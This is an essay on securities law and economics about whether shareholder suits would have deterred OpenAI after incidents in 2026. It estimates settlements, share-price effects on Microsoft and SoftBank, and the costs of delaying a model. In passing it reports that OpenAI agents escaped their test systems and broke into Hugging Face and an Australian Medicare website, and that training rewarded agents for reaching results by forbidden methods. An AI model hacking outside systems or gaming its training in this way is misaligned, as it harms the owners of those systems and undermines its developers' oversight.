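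OpenAI made changes after both incidents. By August 26 it had paused some work on its models and delayed the release of its next model, Astra. In September Altman told staff that the company might slow its most advanced work, and he told *Fortune* that it had discussed pausing whenever its models reached a new level of ability. OpenAI apologised and promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). In October its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that new measures would prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

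OpenAI did all this without facing an event-driven suit, so any estimate of what such a suit would have added has to use the pressure that already existed as its baseline.

### What investors could have alleged

If OpenAI had listed at the start of 2026, investors who bought before the break-ins would have to find a false statement about safety from that period. A general promise to test models carefully would be too vague. A specific claim, such as the invented example "our test systems have no access to the internet", would be more useful because the observations in late May would have contradicted it.

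Intent would be harder to prove. An internal team and some on-call staff saw the warnings, and nothing suggests that they also wrote the company's public statements. In the Equifax case, the judge treated what two senior technology executives knew as the company's own knowledge, but on-call engineers are probably too junior for their knowledge to count in the same way. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", which is closer to an admission of carelessness than of fraud.

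Investors who bought after July 21 would have a better case, because senior managers certainly knew by then that agents had escaped. The most interesting statement is the August 26 report, which described break-ins at other companies' customers as well as at Hugging Face. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach two weeks earlier, but the Australian government had not yet heard of it, so the report evidently did not mention it. Investors could call the report a half-truth, because readers might have thought it listed every victim.

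OpenAI could reply that the report was about a different incident from the Medicare breach. That is a good defence unless the report implied that there were no other cases. Investors would also have to show that whoever approved the report knew about the Medicare breach or was reckless about it, and the security team's records don't prove that.

Shareholders who sued would have some evidence that the omission mattered to investors. The breach was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and it strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Reliance would be easy to establish for a heavily traded company, but proving a loss would depend on whether the share price fell when the news came out.

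Even if all this succeeded, the class might include only people who bought shares between August 26 and about September 23. As in the BP case, the suit would mainly punish what the company said after an accident, not the decisions that led to it.

### How shares in Microsoft and SoftBank moved

OpenAI has no market price, but two listed companies, Microsoft and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, own large stakes in it. If investors had thought the break-ins seriously damaged OpenAI, those companies' shares should have fallen.

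| Date in 2026 | Main news | Market movement |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | First Tokyo session after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach | Nikkei index down 0.2% |
| July 24 | Alphabet's shares had dropped over its spending plans | SoftBank down 7.1% |
| July 30 | Microsoft's cloud results | Microsoft's biggest one-day gain since 2008 |
| September 14 | OpenAI would not list in 2026, and AI executives called for a slowdown | SoftBank down more than 10% |
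| September 24 | The Medicare breach | SoftBank up more than 7% at one point |
| Early December | OpenAI was reportedly missing its revenue target | Microsoft down more than 3% |

The July 22 figure comes from comparing the closing prices in Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end higher on chip share gains* (2026) and News On Japan's *Nikkei Rebounds as Chip Buying Offsets Yen and Oil Worries*. It is only weak evidence about SoftBank, which is one of 225 companies in the index. SoftBank fell more than 7% two days later, but 金融界's *日经225股价指数收盘下跌2.7% 受芯片股拖累 软银跌超7%铠侠跌超9%* (2026) attributes the day's falls to Alphabet's spending. If OpenAI had been listed, its shares might well have fallen for the same reason, and investors would have had to separate that loss from any effect of the breach.

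Microsoft added $480 billion of market value nine days after OpenAI's admission, according to Gerut's *Microsoft's stock has biggest one-day gain since 2008* (2026). *Japanische Investment-Holding* (2026) reports that SoftBank's shares rose in September while the Medicare breach was in the news. There is no sign of a large loss, though neither rise shows that investors welcomed the break-ins.

Smaller losses could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose the Hugging Face news cut OpenAI's value by 2%, or $20 billion. A company worth $3 trillion that owned a quarter of OpenAI would lose less than 0.2% of its own value. A $200 billion company that owned a tenth would lose 1%. Neither loss would stand out from ordinary daily share price movements.

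News about OpenAI's finances had a more visible effect on share prices. Microsoft's shares fell in December after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled below its target (International Business Times, *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets*, 2026). SoftBank's shares fell in September after news that OpenAI would not list in 2026 (Xinhua, *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh*, 2026).

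Altman had given safety as his reason for delaying the listing, so SoftBank's shareholders visibly lost more from OpenAI's caution than from its accidents. But SoftBank had just borrowed another $11.87 billion for OpenAI (Stanciuc, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, 2026), so any delay would have worried its shareholders.

### What a suit would cost a $1 trillion company

To estimate the settlement, suppose that OpenAI was listed and worth $1 trillion, and that class members had bought 40% of the shares at an inflated price and still held them. They claim the full loss in those shares' value. The settlement is 3% of the claim, Cornerstone's median for claims above $1 billion. The last column reduces it by 36%, the dismissal rate for event-driven suits in Strauss's sample.

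| Fall in share price | Loss of company value | Class's claim | Settlement | Average cost after dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2% | $20 billion | $8 billion | $240 million | $154 million |
| 10% | $100 billion | $40 billion | $1.2 billion | $768 million |

These figures are probably too high for a company that has just listed. Anthropic's main offering was about 6% of its shares. If OpenAI had sold a similar fraction and only those buyers could claim, the settlements would be about $36 million and $180 million.

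OpenAI's revenue was approaching $70 billion in October, according to Dina's *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (2026). Suppose that is an annual rate, and that a new model would raise it by 10%. Delaying the model by a month would then cost $583 million in sales. (The lost profit would be smaller, but the company might also lose customers permanently.)

If OpenAI cared only about the settlement, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed all risk of an accident that cut the share price by 2%. For an accident that cut the price by 10%, the delay would have to reduce the risk by 76 percentage points, which few safety measures could do.

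As in the Anthropic example, the fall in the company's value is a much stronger reason to delay than the threat of a suit. If an accident would reduce the company's value by 2%, a delay would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the accident by at least 2.92 percentage points. Adding the threat of a suit reduces that threshold only to 2.89 points, so the suit could change the decision only if it was already extremely close.

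### Accidents that investors ignore

The 0% row may be the most realistic for the Medicare breach. Even if an agent broke into a hospital's systems and endangered patients, its developer's expected profits might not fall much, and investors would then have no loss to recover.

Defenders of shareholder suits can reply that the share price may fall later. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. If one of these investigations had led to restrictions on OpenAI's models, its shares might have dropped, and investors could have argued that the company had hidden the problems that led to the restrictions. They could also have cited the investigation itself, and official investigations helped many of the investors in Strauss's sample.

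That is a plausible route to a successful suit, but the regulator would supply most of the deterrence. Shareholders could bring a derivative suit without a fall in the share price, but they would have to show that directors had ignored warnings, and the June 27 alert went to on-call staff.

Outsiders can sue under laws that don't require a fall in share price. On November 12, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court to block their development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The groups want an injunction under the state's unfair competition law. A judge may be reluctant to halt work at five companies, but a successful suit would restrict what developers do, not just what they tell investors.

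### Harm beyond the company's value

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of harm, and a safety measure would reduce its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $10 billion to the world but at most $1 billion to the owners of a $1 trillion company. If it costs $2 billion, the owners would be better off without it.

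A shareholder suit can't close that gap, because a company bankrupted by the accident has no money left to pay investors. Insurance would not close it either. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's registration statement that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

The best reply is that suits over smaller accidents can help prevent the largest ones. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by methods they were not supposed to use. Its staff had also let a test continue after a warning. More capable agents could do far more damage under the same conditions, so a company that fixed these problems after a minor break-in might avoid a disaster.

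But a small accident leads to only a small penalty. If a break-in costs the company 2% of its value, investors can claim only part of that 2%, even if the same weakness could later cause a catastrophe. A regulator, by contrast, could base a fine on how bad the accident might have been.

### The cost of slowing down alone

A developer that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. If investors thought a month's delay had left a $1 trillion company permanently behind, and valued it 1% lower, they would lose $10 billion, much more than any settlement in the table above.

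Suits could even make safety delays more expensive. Suppose a listed OpenAI had promised investors a new model by September, then postponed it for safety reasons, and its shares fell. Investors could claim that it had hidden the safety problems. If it had released the model on time and nothing had gone wrong, it would probably have faced no suit over the same concealment. Disclosing the problems early would protect the company in both cases, but a company that had not done so would have a reason to release the model on schedule.

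The threat of shareholder lawsuits applies to competitors too, but not equally, which weakens the usual reply that it doesn't put any one company at a disadvantage. SpaceX has banned shareholder class actions, and a fall in the value of Alphabet's AI business has less effect on its share price.

A better reply is that lawsuits could help developers trust each other's promises. Altman suggested in September that the leading companies might be close to a pact to slow development. Each company would want to know that the others were complying, and a statement such as "we have paused training" is specific enough for a court to test. If a listed developer made that statement falsely, its investors might be able to sue.

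Shareholders would still need to show a loss. On learning that the company had kept working while its competitors stood still, some investors might fear fines or public anger, but others might be pleased. If the share price rose, the company would owe its shareholders nothing for breaking its promise.

### Whether OpenAI would have published less

OpenAI's August report described warnings that staff had missed, which made it unusually useful to anyone who might want to sue the company. AI executives and policy experts had been demanding more detail (Forlini, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). A listed company's lawyers would probably have tried to remove the most damaging passages or prevent publication. Outsiders, including other AI developers with similar weaknesses, would then have learned less.

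The threat of a suit could also discourage a company from looking for problems, as the Equifax case suggested. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through billions of training and evaluation runs. Until then, investors could hardly have accused it of deliberately hiding the breach. If OpenAI had not searched after the Hugging Face break-in, a judge might have called that reckless, but recklessness is harder to prove than knowledge of a recorded breach.

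The strongest reply is that a suit that survived the motion to dismiss would lead to discovery. Investors could then demand the messages that explained why staff let the test continue on June 27, and why the company waited 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded. OpenAI's managers would know that leaving these details out of a report might not keep them secret.

On November 23, at one senator's request, an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach. They showed that OpenAI's email went unnoticed for more than a day and that the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach for nine days. Parliament got these papers about two months after the breach became public, whereas an event-driven suit might take years to reach discovery. Discovery could go further into OpenAI's own files, but much of what investors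 found might stay confidential if the company settled.

Lawsuits can also make delay expensive, because each day a company conceals an accident, more people buy shares at the inflated price. Suppose the Medicare news would have cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 2%, and that each trading day new investors bought 0.2% of the shares and kept them. Each day of concealment would add $40 million to their claim, or $1.2 million to a settlement at 3% of the claim. The roughly 30 trading days between August 12 and the public announcement would add $36 million to the settlement.

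At $70 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $192 million a day, so an extra $1.2 million would give it little reason to disclose sooner. It would also owe nothing for the delay unless its silence had made another statement misleading. A duty to report serious incidents and a larger penalty for reporting late would together solve both problems, but lawmakers or regulators would have to create them.
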